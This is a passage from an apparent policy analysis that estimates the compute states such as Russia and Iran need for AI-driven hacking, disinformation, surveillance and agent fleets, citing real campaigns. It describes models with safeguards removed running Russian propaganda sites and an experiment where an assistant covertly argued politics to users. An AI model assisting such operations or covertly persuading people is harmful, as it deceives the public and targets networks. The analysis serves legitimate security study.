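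Anthropic has not published the number of tokens involved, but even a high guess comes to a modest amount of compute. Running the break-in example from the first table in full ten times against each of 30 targets would take one H20 node 41 days without caching. With 250 accelerators, the lowest estimate for Iran before the strike on Sharif, it would take a little over a day.

A state that wanted to repeat the operation could probably also download a model at least as capable as the one the Chinese group used. The campaign took place before Opus 4.5 came out, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 now matches Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated networks. Anthropic's monitoring exposed the original campaign, but Anthropic could not monitor a model that the state had downloaded and ran itself.

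In the other case, a young man in Ethiopia, working alone, used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes the investigation by the security firm OALABS. His instructions were often vague, and the models filled in the details. He held more than 1,000 sessions with the two models. If each session used 10 million tokens, which is a guess, one H20 node would need two weeks to process them all.

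Uren thinks the same hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, running on his own computer. He claims only that open models speed up the work of people who know what they are doing, not that they can run whole campaigns unaided. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, adds that opportunistic attackers rarely need newly discovered flaws, because they can still exploit old, unpatched ones. For attacks of this kind, compute hardly limits any government.

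Both cases relied on hosted models, and neither shows that an open-weight model would have worked as well against the same targets. They do show that a real campaign can be much smaller than one of 730 runs a day.

### Whether costly inference favours attackers

Mid-tier states have far less compute than the countries they attack, but this might not protect those countries. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that the best AI tools cost more the longer they run, unlike traditional security software, which defenders can use everywhere because it costs almost nothing to run on one more computer. A defender has to pay for these AI tools to check every system it wants to protect, while an attacker pays only for the systems it chooses to target. Withers adds that complex software contains so many flaws that more powerful tools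 will keep finding new ones.

Suppose a country's defenders test each of its 10,000 important networks once a month, using 100 million tokens per test. They need a trillion tokens a month. An attacker who picks 100 of those networks and makes ten attempts on each needs 100 billion tokens, a tenth as much. To match those ten attempts on every network, the defenders would need 100 times as much compute as the attacker.

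Withers writes that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. He devotes more space to the possibility that attackers will gain the advantage because it would be so destabilising, not because the evidence for it is stronger. The effect depends on how much future tools gain from additional inference, and he expects it to matter most for well-resourced attackers.

In this example, a rich country could also test the networks itself. At $85 per run, testing all 10,000 would cost $850,000 a month, which is trivial for such a country. Matching the attacker's ten attempts would cost $8.5 million. AI companies have also begun to cover part of such costs. OpenAI has offered defenders $1 billion in credits (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*). That would buy about six million runs at $168 each, the cost of a typical successful run on Zero Energy.

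Defenders can also share their results, which attackers who work in secret mostly cannot. When one company finds a flaw in a popular program and the maker repairs it, everyone who installs the update is safer. Finding the flaw takes the same work whether the program has ten users or ten million. Defenders also don't always need the most expensive model. When AISI had several models examine a copy of its own cloud systems, all of them found problems worth fixing.

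Some of the defenders' work also gains little from more inference. Kassianik and colleagues' results suggest that an investigator needs a good model and a sensible method far more than a large amount of inference. That weakens Withers's argument as it applies to detecting and investigating attacks, though it still holds for finding flaws.

His argument is strongest for organisations that cannot fix the flaws they learn about. A small hospital might receive free credits and a long list of flaws but have nobody to repair them, and an attacker can look for such places. These defenders run short of staff before they run short of tokens, which benefits a state with few chips as much as one with many.

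### What runs out before compute

The attackers may also run short of people. Withers notes that sophisticated operations have taken months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, and considers this one reason Russia's cyberattacks played only a modest part in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Agents reduce this labour but do not eliminate it. If people did 10 to 20 percent of a job that would take an expert 20 hours, each run would need two to four hours of human time. The 730 daily runs in the example would then require 180 to 365 people working eight-hour days. A team of 50 could supervise 100 to 200 runs a day, which 14 to 27 nodes could handle even without caching.

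A service could let its agents work with less supervision, but an agent that invents results wastes the analysts' time, and one that damages the wrong network could cause a diplomatic crisis. A state that doesn't mind collateral damage has less reason to check its agents' work, which Withers counts as another advantage for attackers.

The tests on The Last Ones began with the agent already inside the network, so they did not test whether it could break in. In a real operation, the attacker must first gain access, and the available model may not find a way into a well-defended organisation. More compute helps with the search only if the model can recognise a flaw when it reads one.

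Secrecy limits how many attempts a state can make. In a test, ten failures cost only tokens. On a real network, each of them may alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and a chance q of being noticed and ending the operation, and otherwise the attacker can try again. Then:

chance of getting in before the defenders notice = p ÷ (p + q)

With Kimi K3's success rate of one in ten and a 30 percent chance of detection, the attacker has a one in four chance of breaking into a given target. More compute doesn't change that chance, although the attacker can move on to other targets. To improve it, the state needs a better or stealthier model.

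Stealth takes little compute. *StealthBench* (2026) used a panel of three AI models to judge whether agents had solved hacking challenges discreetly. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 cost about $0.55 per discreet success, and Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.08. GLM-5.2's cost per discreet success was 1.7 times its cost per success of any kind. However, AI judges reading a record are a weak substitute for a security team, and the challenges were much smaller than a company network.

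A shortage of people or access, or the need for secrecy, will usually limit a campaign against a few dozen chosen targets before compute does. Compute matters more if agents need little supervision. By AISI's trend, work that takes a skilled person a week takes an agent billions of tokens, so a months-long operation against a well-defended network could use tens of billions of tokens. The cost would be noticeable for an intelligence service running 100 such operations at once.

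Compute is most likely to be the limit when a state wants to hit many targets at once, as it might at the start of a war. Ten Kimi K3 runs against each of 1,000 networks within 24 hours would take roughly 23,000 H20s without caching, or 1,400 to 3,000 with good caching. Russia could probably assemble enough accelerators for the cached runs from civilian data centres. Iran would need most or all of the accelerators it is likely to have owned before the strike on Sharif. To make the same attempts with a tenth as many, it would have to start ten days earlier.

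## How much compute a mass influence operation needs

The model behind an influence operation mostly writes, which is the work weak chips do best, whereas a hacking agent mostly reads. The compute needed depends on what the operation makes. A post takes about a hundred tokens, a conversation takes thousands, and a few seconds of video can use as much energy as thousands of chat replies.

### Posts, conversations, voices and video

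In LMSYS's tests, one H20 generated up to 61 million tokens of short text a day with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That is about 610,000 posts of 100 tokens, or 47,000 articles of 1,000 words.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued about British politics with paid participants. The models' replies averaged 294 words and the median conversation had six turns, so the AI wrote about 2,400 tokens in a typical conversation. Conversations were shorter in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), where the chatbot wrote a median of 614 to 757 words.

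A reasoning model generates far more text than the recipient sees. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight Qwen 3 32B on one B200. An ordinary chat reply took 627 tokens and 95 joules on average, while an answer to a hard science question, with reasoning switched on, took 7,035 tokens and 2,192 joules. The longer answer used 23 times the energy for 11 times the tokens because the chip had room for fewer of the longer requests at once.

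A phone call with a cloned voice needs three models: one to transcribe the other person's speech, a language model to write the answer, and one to speak it. The speech models can be small, but each answer has to arrive within a second or two. When LMSYS ran 32 requests per H20, the model generated about 22 tokens per second for each request, several times faster than people talk. At that rate, an operator could generate answers for about 32 calls at once per chip, if the delay before each answer is kept short.

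Generating an image takes little compute. The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives a time of 0.83 seconds for an image of about a million pixels on two H100s. Video takes much longer. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, timed seven open models on an H100, and the largest, Wan 2.1 14B, took 31 minutes to generate a clip of about five seconds. Such models start from random noise and remove it in repeated steps. The time grows in proportion to the number of steps, but roughly with the square of the number of frames, so generating short clips and joining them takes much less time than generating one long video.

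Newer models are faster. In *WorldReasonBench* (2026), generating a five-second clip took between 30 seconds and five minutes on an H100. The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* reports reducing the time to 26 seconds by using a lower resolution and four steps instead of the 50 that Delavande and colleagues used.

| Product | Compute per item | Items per accelerator per day |
|---|---|---|
| Post | 100 tokens | 610,000 |
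| Article of 1,000 words | 1,300 tokens | 47,000 |
| Conversation with six replies | 2,400 tokens | 25,000 |
| The same with long reasoning | 42,000 tokens | 1,450 |
| Ten-minute call with a cloned voice | one of 32 places for ten minutes | 4,600 |
| Image | 0.83 seconds on two H100s | 52,000 |
| Five-second clip, fast settings | 26 seconds on one H100 | 3,300 |
| Five-second clip, slower model | 5 minutes on one H100 | 290 |
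| Five-second clip, Wan 2.1 14B | 31 minutes on one H100 | 46 |

The rows for text and calls assume an H20 running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and they leave out the processing of prompts and speech.

Live video needs the most compute of any product. *Helios* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, cites a system that reached 11 frames per second on a B200 and 6.7 on an H100, both too slow for smooth video, and notes that some supposedly real-time systems need eight GPUs. Even if one accelerator could serve one viewer, 10,000 simultaneous video calls would take 10,000 accelerators, compared with about 310 for the same number of voice calls. Software that only swaps the face in a real person's video needs much less compute, so a state could still use it to fake a few important calls.

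### Puri's estimates from past campaigns

Puri based the size of his modelled disinformation campaign on a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets in two weeks around the Brexit referendum. His phishing case was a 2015 fraud that cost the American company Ubiquiti more than $46 million, which he modelled as ten emails to each of about 1,000 employees. His other two cases were DeepNude, an app for making fake nude pictures, at about 100,000 images in a month, and a live phone scam that used a cloned voice.

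He then ran small text, image and speech models on a V100 and recorded how much arithmetic and memory traffic each item took. Dividing the total by the time available gives the speed the hardware must reach:

speed needed = work for all items ÷ length of the campaign

Since nobody knows exactly how such a campaign would be set up, Puri repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. For the disinformation campaign, these were 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, a model with 2 to 30 billion parameters, and a length of 15 to 30 days. He took the range that contained 95 percent of the results, then multiplied its upper end by ten to allow for background research and reasoning, and divided its lower end by ten to allow for more efficient software. Ten V100s could supply enough compute for even these raised upper estimates, and he noted that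 they would cost only thousands of dollars on eBay.

A rough check supports him on disinformation. The largest version of that campaign comes to 10 million tokens over 15 days, or about 8 tokens per second. His tenfold margin may be too small for a model that reasons at length, since 7,000 tokens of reasoning before each post would multiply the total by about 70. Even then, the campaign would need only about 550 tokens per second, less than LMSYS got from one H20.

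The conclusion is weaker for other campaigns. The voice scam in the simulation involves one exchange at a time, so it shows little about the hardware needed for thousands of simultaneous calls. Puri also compared the chips' speed but not their memory. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a V100 has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory, so the operator would have to compress the model or spread it over several chips.

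The most important assumption is that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough. Puri cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters changed political views about as much as many larger ones. He also analysed over 5,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that the size needed for an average score of 35 percent on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. He expects that small models will soon be able to run these campaigns if they cannot already. He concedes that developers may have tuned their models to do well on such tests, so the size needed for practical work could be falling more slowly.

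Past cases may also understate the size of future campaigns, because people had to write or arrange the content, whereas a state with AI could post far more. Puri replies that a bigger campaign does not always have more effect, and that the Brexit network was modest in size but is thought to have influenced a major political event. He accepts that limits on compute would help against mass surveillance and drone swarms, where scale directly increases the harm.

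### A million posts and a million conversations

Suppose a state wants a million posts a day, and each 500-token prompt produces ten posts of 100 tokens. The model reads 50 million tokens a day and writes 100 million. At the rates LMSYS measured for short texts, this takes the equivalent of three H20s. The operator would need a full node of eight H20s to load DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the work would use less than half of the node's time.

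Now suppose the state holds a daily conversation with each of a million people. In each conversation, the model first reads 2,000 tokens of instructions and notes about the person, then writes six replies. At 7,000 tokens per reply, it writes 42 billion tokens a day. This is a high estimate, because political small talk should need less reasoning than the science questions in Chung and colleagues' test.

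| Operation | H20s for writing | H20s for reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million posts | 1.6 | 1.3 | 3 |
| A million conversations, no reasoning | 39 | 54 | 93 |
| A million conversations, long reasoning | 690 | 54 | about 740 |
| The same, with the cache deleted between replies | 690 | 470 | about 1,160 |

The last row matters because people on messaging apps may take hours to reply, and the operator may lack the memory to keep a million caches for that long.

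These totals also assume that conversations are spread evenly over the day, but people expect answers when they are online. If half of all conversations fell within the same four hours, the busiest period would need three times the average capacity, or 2,200 to 3,500 H20s with reasoning. A tenth of Russia's accelerators would be enough only if its stock is well above the low estimate. Iran probably never owned enough accelerators to meet that peak.

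A smaller model makes the operation much easier. The number of chips follows from the energy per reply:

accelerators = replies per day × energy per reply ÷ (power of one chip × 86,400 seconds)

Generating six million replies a day with Qwen 3 32B would take about 150 B200s with reasoning and seven without, assuming each chip draws about one kilowatt. Iran is unlikely to have B200s and would need more of its older chips. Chung and colleagues found that H100s typically used about 50% more energy than B200s for the same work. Each H100 also draws less power, so the operation would need at least 330 of them with reasoning.

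### Russian models on Russian servers

Russia already has an influence network that runs its own models. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes CopyCop, a group of fake news sites very likely operated by John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence (the GRU). The network set up over 300 sites in the first nine months of 2025. Its operators probably use one of two 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 from which other developers removed the safeguards. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the servers.

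The evidence that the network hosts its own models is fairly strong. A French television interview with Dougan showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models locally. Recorded Future also found a login page for a chat program on a site linked to him. Dougan has publicly complained that Western models are biased against Russia, so he seems to have chosen his own servers to control the content.

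Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* puts the Russian network's output at more than 19,000 articles a month. At 1,300 tokens each, that averages about ten tokens per second. A gaming card that reads its memory at one terabyte per second could generate up to 250 tokens per second for a single request, using a model of about 8 billion parameters stored at half a byte each.

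The small model left chatbot messages in some articles, such as a note that its knowledge ended in January 2023 or a request for clearer instructions. Recorded Future links these mistakes to the local models, because removing safeguards can make a model worse at following instructions. The GRU could easily afford the hardware for a better model, so a shortage of chips is an unlikely explanation.

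CopyCop's success doesn't come from volume either. Another Russian network, Portal Kombat, probably publishes more, but CopyCop's stories spread more consistently across several social media platforms, with help from pro-Russian influencers. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or attracted mentions on social media. The others published rewritten news.

### Iran's videos in 2026

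Recorded Future's July 2026 report on Iran concludes that AI helped the country most in propaganda. The best-known examples are Lego-style videos that mock President Trump and Prime Minister Netanyahu. Explosive Media, the group behind them, says AI lets it make a two-minute video in about 24 hours.

A single H100 could sustain that pace. A two-minute video consists of 24 five-second clips. If the makers generated ten versions of each clip and each version took five minutes, the chip would take 20 hours. They may well use commercial services instead.

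Another campaign used 47 fake accounts to post fake videos of American soldiers' funerals and grieving families, which got over 40 million views. The security company Cyabra thinks hundreds of the videos came from only two or three prompts. If there were 500 videos of 30 seconds each, a node of eight H100s could generate them in about 31 hours, assuming each GPU takes five minutes to generate a five-second clip. Showing the videos to more people requires no more inference, whereas conversing with each additional person does.

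Iranian diplomats' accounts got even more views, nearly a billion in 50 days, for posts that included AI-generated memes. The war must have attracted many of these viewers, and official accounts already had an audience. View counts also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

Recorded Future is cautious about who made the most popular material. Explosive Media calls itself independent, although its representative told the BBC that the Iranian regime is a customer. State outlets reposted the videos almost immediately, but there is little evidence that the state produced them. Recorded Future thinks it very likely that the government hires or co-opts private groups. If so, some of the compute behind Iranian propaganda may belong to contractors or foreign AI companies, and the number of accelerators the state owns is a poor measure of how much it can publish.

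### Whether larger models or more inference persuade better

A shortage of chips would matter more if large models were much more persuasive than small ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and measured how far a conversation moved their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale. Ten times as much training compute was associated with an extra 1.59 points of movement. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, though they are thought to be the same size and to differ only in their later training.

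The experiments also tested a method that uses more inference, in which the model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and a second model picked the one it expected to persuade best. This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Twelve replies from the small model take about as much arithmetic as one from Kimi K3, but the small model fits on a gaming card. The difficulty for a state would be the second model, which the researchers had trained on over 56,000 conversations. The method added only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models.

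Longer replies are also more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models beat champion debaters who had prepared for hours. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 55 words, sent at human speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true. The longer replies add about 2,000 tokens per conversation, which any of the three states has enough compute to generate.

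Studies disagree on whether hidden reasoning makes models more persuasive. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), models tried to persuade each other, and switching on reasoning changed the persuader's success by −8.7, −2.4 and +1.7 percentage points for three of them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that in conversations with people, more capable models persuaded better and advanced reasoning models did especially well. But those models also differed in their training, so the result does not isolate the effect of reasoning. A state short of chips could reasonably switch reasoning off, which would reduce the number of H20s needed for the million conversations from about 740 to 93.

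An influence operation could also save some effort on personal profiles, because giving the model information about each person added only 0.43 points on average in the 2025 experiments. Conversation made more difference, with an effect 41 to 52 percent larger than that of a 200-word message. A conversation takes several times as many tokens as a message, but getting people to take part is the bigger obstacle.

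### Accounts, audiences and attention

An operation needs accounts to publish its posts. The Brexit network averaged five tweets per account in two weeks. At that pace, a million posts a day would require 2.8 million accounts, and even ten posts per account per day would require 100,000. Platforms can detect accounts that share the same equipment or repeat each other's messages, and a replacement account starts without followers. But removal does not always end an operation. The Iranian network Storm-2035 was still active after Meta removed accounts in early 2026, and it switched to war propaganda within 24 hours of the first strikes.

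Reaching people costs far more than writing to them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people to see it, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. At $2 per chip-hour and LMSYS's rate for short texts, writing one conversation costs about a fifth of a cent, or three cents with long reasoning. If one conversation in ten changed a vote, compute would cost 2 to 33 cents per persuaded voter. According to the paper, chatbot campaigns would be harder to expand than traditional ones because few voters would come across the chatbots.

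Those who do take part may not stay persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They also note that the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is hard to achieve with people who aren't being paid.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people while they used it for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use an assistant they had built on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used a normal assistant and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to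 change their minds.

The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The models could persuade people, but the subject rarely came up in the hidden-persuasion group, where 40 percent of people never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant. The experiment covers one policy and does not test fake accounts on social media, which can raise any subject but have to compete for attention.

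A state that ran its own popular assistant would also have to answer users' ordinary questions. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, or about 80 in all, and basic income came up in only two or three. If a million people used a state's assistant that often, and their conversations were as short as the political ones, the state would need about 130 H20s to run it without reasoning. Any of the three states might find that many chips, but it would also have to persuade a million people to choose its assistant over the ones they already use.

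## How many autonomous agents a state could run

A cyber or influence campaign involves a limited amount of work, so a state with few chips can often manage one by starting earlier or finishing later. But a government's daily work is ongoing, and agents that do part of it have to keep up. If new documents arrive faster than the agents can read them, the backlog keeps growing, so the state needs enough chips for the normal load and some to spare for busy periods.

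Agents also take up memory while they work. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reported that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and people for 1.4 trillion, and that the agents were mostly rereading text. Rereading takes little arithmetic as long as the system keeps each agent's history in the KV cache. An agent that runs all day therefore takes up memory that no other agent can use that day.

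Different parts of a government will also compete for the same chips to run their agents. A hacking unit can schedule its break-ins for when demand is low, but in a crisis the analysts, military planners and hackers will all ask for more agents at the same time.

### What a state might use them for

An intelligence service could assign an agent to each foreign ministry or arms factory it follows. The agent would read reports as they came in and keep a long file on its subject. These agents would need long contexts but write fairly little. People would still have to read the results. If 5,000 agents each wrote one page a day, 100 analysts would each have 50 pages to read daily.

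Software work would include maintaining government systems, building hacking tools and checking the state's own networks for flaws. The public benchmarks cover coding agents, so estimates of fleet size are most reliable for software work. Military planners could have agents play out many versions of an operation. Demand for these agents would be low in most months and much higher just before a war.

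Surveillance could need the most compute, depending on how many people the state wants to watch. If Iran had a model read 5,000 tokens of messages a day for each of its roughly 90 million people, the model would have to read 450 billion tokens a day. LMSYS's measurements imply that one node of H20s running DeepSeek-V4-Pro can read 730 million tokens a day, so the job would take about 4,900 accelerators, more than Iran has probably ever owned. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs about a sixth as much arithmetic to read a token and could do the job with roughly 820, which is still a large part of Iran's national stock. Reading the messages of 100,000 suspects would take less than one node with either model.

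### From accelerators to agents

The size of a fleet is:

agents served = accelerators × agents per accelerator × share of time the hardware is available

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts one agent as one continuously running session of a model, and the estimates below do the same. They also assume that the hardware is available 80 percent of the time, which allows for repairs, software updates and power cuts. For a service that could use civilian chips only for eight hours each night, that figure would be at most one third.

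The number of agents an accelerator can run depends on the chip, the model and the length of the agents' histories. All the estimates are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with histories of either 27,000 tokens, the average input in the AA-AgentPerf benchmark, or 88,000 tokens, the median in the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded.

The benchmark gives 57.5 agents per GB300, a newer chip, at the shorter length. That figure already includes the chips needed for prefill, because the system has to do all of the agents' reading and writing. If the number of agents falls in proportion to the length of the history, a GB300 can serve about 18 agents at 88,000 tokens. This estimate is probably too low, since a B300, a similar chip with the same amount of memory, has room for about 60 histories of that length.

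The older chips are harder to judge. AA-AgentPerf found that an H200 could serve 1.4 agents, which scales to 0.43 at the longer length by the same proportion, but the system it tested was not well tuned. LMSYS's well-tuned H20s, from the same generation, give a higher estimate. That estimate leaves out the chips used for prefill, which LMSYS ran on separate machines, so they have to be added.

At the longer length, an agent reads about 4,400 new tokens per step if the cache supplies 95 percent of its input, and writes 413. An H20 serving 16 such agents gives each one about 30 tokens per second, so writing takes 14 seconds. Reading the new text and waiting for a tool add about another second, given that NVIDIA puts the benchmark's median tool delay at one second. Then:

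new input from 16 agents = 16 × 4,400 ÷ 15 ≈ 4,700 tokens per second

One H20 can process about 1,060 input tokens per second, so these 16 agents need 5.4 chips (4.4 for prefill and one for generating output), or about three agents per chip. For the shorter length, the estimate assumes 24 agents per output chip, each reading 500 new tokens and writing 400 per step. At LMSYS's slower prefill rate for short inputs, this comes to about nine agents per chip.

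| Stock | Agents with 27,000 tokens | Agents with 88,000 tokens | Closest national stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 older chips | 1,100 to 7,200 | 340 to 2,400 | **Iran before the Sharif strike**, or a tenth of Russia's low estimate |
| 10,000 older chips | 11,000 to 72,000 | 3,400 to 24,000 | **Russia's low estimate**, with every chip in use |
| 100,000 older chips | 110,000 to 720,000 | 34,000 to 240,000 | none, twice Russia's high estimate |
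| 1,000 newer chips | 46,000 | 14,000 | none known |
| 10,000 newer chips | 460,000 | 140,000 | none known |
| 100,000 newer chips | 4.6 million | 1.4 million | none, more than Armenia's planned data centre |

North Korea is missing from the table because there is too little evidence of what it owns. The money from the Binance theft of October 2026 could pay for the 10,000 chips in the second row if the country found a seller.

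A Russian security service that took a tenth of the national stock would have 1,000 to 5,000 accelerators, enough to run 340 to 12,000 agents with long histories. The number is probably in the lower part of that range, because many of Russia's documented chips are A100s and V100s, which have less memory than an H20 and cannot compute directly in the compact number formats that DeepSeek uses.

Without the cache, the older chips would have to process all 88,000 tokens again at every step, and could run only about one agent for every three or four chips instead of three agents per chip. A state with too little memory could keep idle agents' caches on ordinary disks, which are slower but cheap and easy to buy.

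The choice of model matters about as much as the chips. V4.1-Flash would allow roughly three to six times as many agents where arithmetic is the limit, while a stolen frontier model would allow far fewer. Li and Bye estimate that the chips produced over two years could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million with frontier models, so each frontier agent needs 11 to 58 times as much hardware. By that ratio, Russia's 10,000 chips could run between 190 and 6,500 frontier agents at the shorter length. The ratio may be too high, because Epoch AI based the frontier figures partly on the hourly price of an agent's work, which includes the developers' profits.

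### Megawatts and working hours

The second row of the table, 10,000 older chips, would need between 11 and 22 megawatts. The higher figure uses the 2.17 kilowatts that Shan and colleagues allow per B200. The lower one uses about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing power, based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used 1.9 gigawatts. At the shorter length, a megawatt would support between 500 and 6,500 agents on older chips, compared with about 21,000 on GB300s. Even so, Russia can easily spare 22 megawatts.

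An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, and a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent supplies the hours of 4.2 people, the ratio Li and Bye use. The 3,400 to 24,000 long-context agents in the second row would supply as many hours as 14,000 to 100,000 full-time staff.

The amount of work done in those hours is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, compares tokens with human work in two ways. A person thinking at 380 words per minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a day. A long-context agent on an H20 generates about 2.4 million tokens a day, which is ten days of human work based on thinking speed, or between 0.3 and three days based on METR's tasks.

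So 24,000 agents might do the daily work of anywhere from 7,000 to 240,000 people, and only on tasks the model can do. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI was similarly uncertain, with a central value of 7 million digital workers and a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The conversion into hours is sound only as a description of how long the agents work.

### Enough compute, and more compute than a rival

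For some operations, the amount of compute the state needs depends little on how much anyone else has. With a few hundred accelerators, it can translate all the messages it intercepts, watch 100,000 suspects or keep a file on every foreign arms factory, even if the United States has millions of accelerators.

Other operations are contests. If an attacker's agents are looking for a flaw that a defender's agents are trying to find and repair, the result depends on which side finds it first. Military planning is similar, since each side tries to anticipate the other's next move. A plan that would have surprised an opponent in 2020 may fail against one whose agents have already examined thousands of variations.

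At a 5 percent success rate, 45 independent attempts give a state a 90 percent chance of at least one success. A rival with 100 times the compute could make 4,500 attempts and be practically certain to succeed, a gain of only ten percentage points. If both sides are instead looking for the best answer to the same problem, and the better one wins, the rival is favored 100 to 1, according to Liu and colleagues' result for independent attempts with the same model.

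The rival could use its advantage to make more attempts, run stronger models or let its agents reason for longer. By Li and Bye's ratio, it could run frontier models where the weaker state runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro and still have between about 1.7 and nine times as many agents. It could also run the same number of agents and let each one reason 100 times longer. The weaker state cannot tell in advance which of these to prepare for.

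A ratio of 100 is realistic. OpenAI has 1.7 million H100-equivalents, 34 to 170 times the number of accelerators in Russia. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that Anthropic probably had over a million at the end of 2025. If Iran had 1,000 chips, OpenAI would have 1,700 times as many. The companies use their chips mainly for customers and research, so the American government could not use all of them against Russia or Iran. But some of those customers are organisations that Russian and Iranian hackers attack.

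A state that cannot buy chips falls further behind rivals that can. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found from chip sales that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have improved more at running agents than at arithmetic, partly because they have more memory and faster links. If agent capacity kept growing at that rate for three years, a rival that grew with the market would have about 97 times its original capacity, while a state that could not buy chips would still have what it started with.

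The next generation of chips could speed this up. Koparkar (2026) reports in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks get up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300s on recorded coding sessions. Nvidia measured this itself and chose the comparison, and "up to" means most workloads will gain less. A state that still runs H100s would not get even part of that improvement.

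A state with a fixed stock of hardware can still do more with it every year. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, though such a state benefits only from the part of that decline that comes from better models. In three years Iran might be able to read every citizen's messages on hardware that can cover only a few million people today, but by then it would have fallen further behind in any contest with the United States.

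### Inference capacity as national power

The case for treating inference capacity as national power comes mainly from the debate over China. Somala argued in *Ban the H20* in early 2025 that the United States had aimed its export controls at training and left China free to buy chips good at inference. The H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, and at small batch sizes it generated up to 20 percent more tokens per second. Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Somala quotes, and most of them probably went to China.

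Somala describes two ways a country can turn this capacity into power. It can spread AI through its economy, and it can build better AI. Reasoning models produce training data for their successors, and research agents can test more ideas when more of them run at once, so a small lead in inference could grow into a large one. He also argues that inference suits China's scattered clusters, which are too poorly connected to train a leading model, and that old chips remain useful for inference much longer than for training.

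The argument about building better AI applies poorly to smaller states, because testing a research agent's ideas takes chips and training the next model takes more. China has companies that can do this at the frontier. Russia has Sber and Yandex, which are far behind, and Iran and North Korea have nothing comparable. Russia, Iran and North Korea can all download the results of Chinese research, which gives them some of the benefit without any of the compute, but no lead over anyone.

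Scattered clusters are as useful to Iran as to China, because Iran can run one copy of a model per server. Somala writes that a chip one generation old might deliver 60 to 70 percent of the current generation's inference performance, but this is more doubtful. LMSYS's test of a single request supports him, since a node of H20s ran at about 70 percent of the speed of a node of B300s. However, in AA-AgentPerf an H200 could serve only about 2 percent as many agents as a GB300, and the higher estimate of nine agents per older chip is still only 16 percent of the GB300's number.

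The difference arises because a fleet does much more prefill and uses larger batches, so arithmetic matters more than it does for one request. Somala anticipated part of this when he noted that DeepSeek's methods for shrinking the KV cache shift work from memory to arithmetic, which widens the gap between new chips and old ones. DeepSeek-V4 shrinks the cache much further than the models he was writing about. A state with old chips can therefore run more agents with each new model, but its increase may be smaller than that of a state with new chips.

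Somala also suggests that efficiency can make up for a lack of hardware. If China had one-fifteenth as much hardware as the United States but used it 30 times as efficiently, it could run twice as much inference. This would work only if China kept its methods secret, and DeepSeek publishes its methods and weights. American companies can use them on their larger stock of hardware, and Russia can use them on its own. Efficient open models therefore let every country run more inference but leave the ratios between countries much the same.

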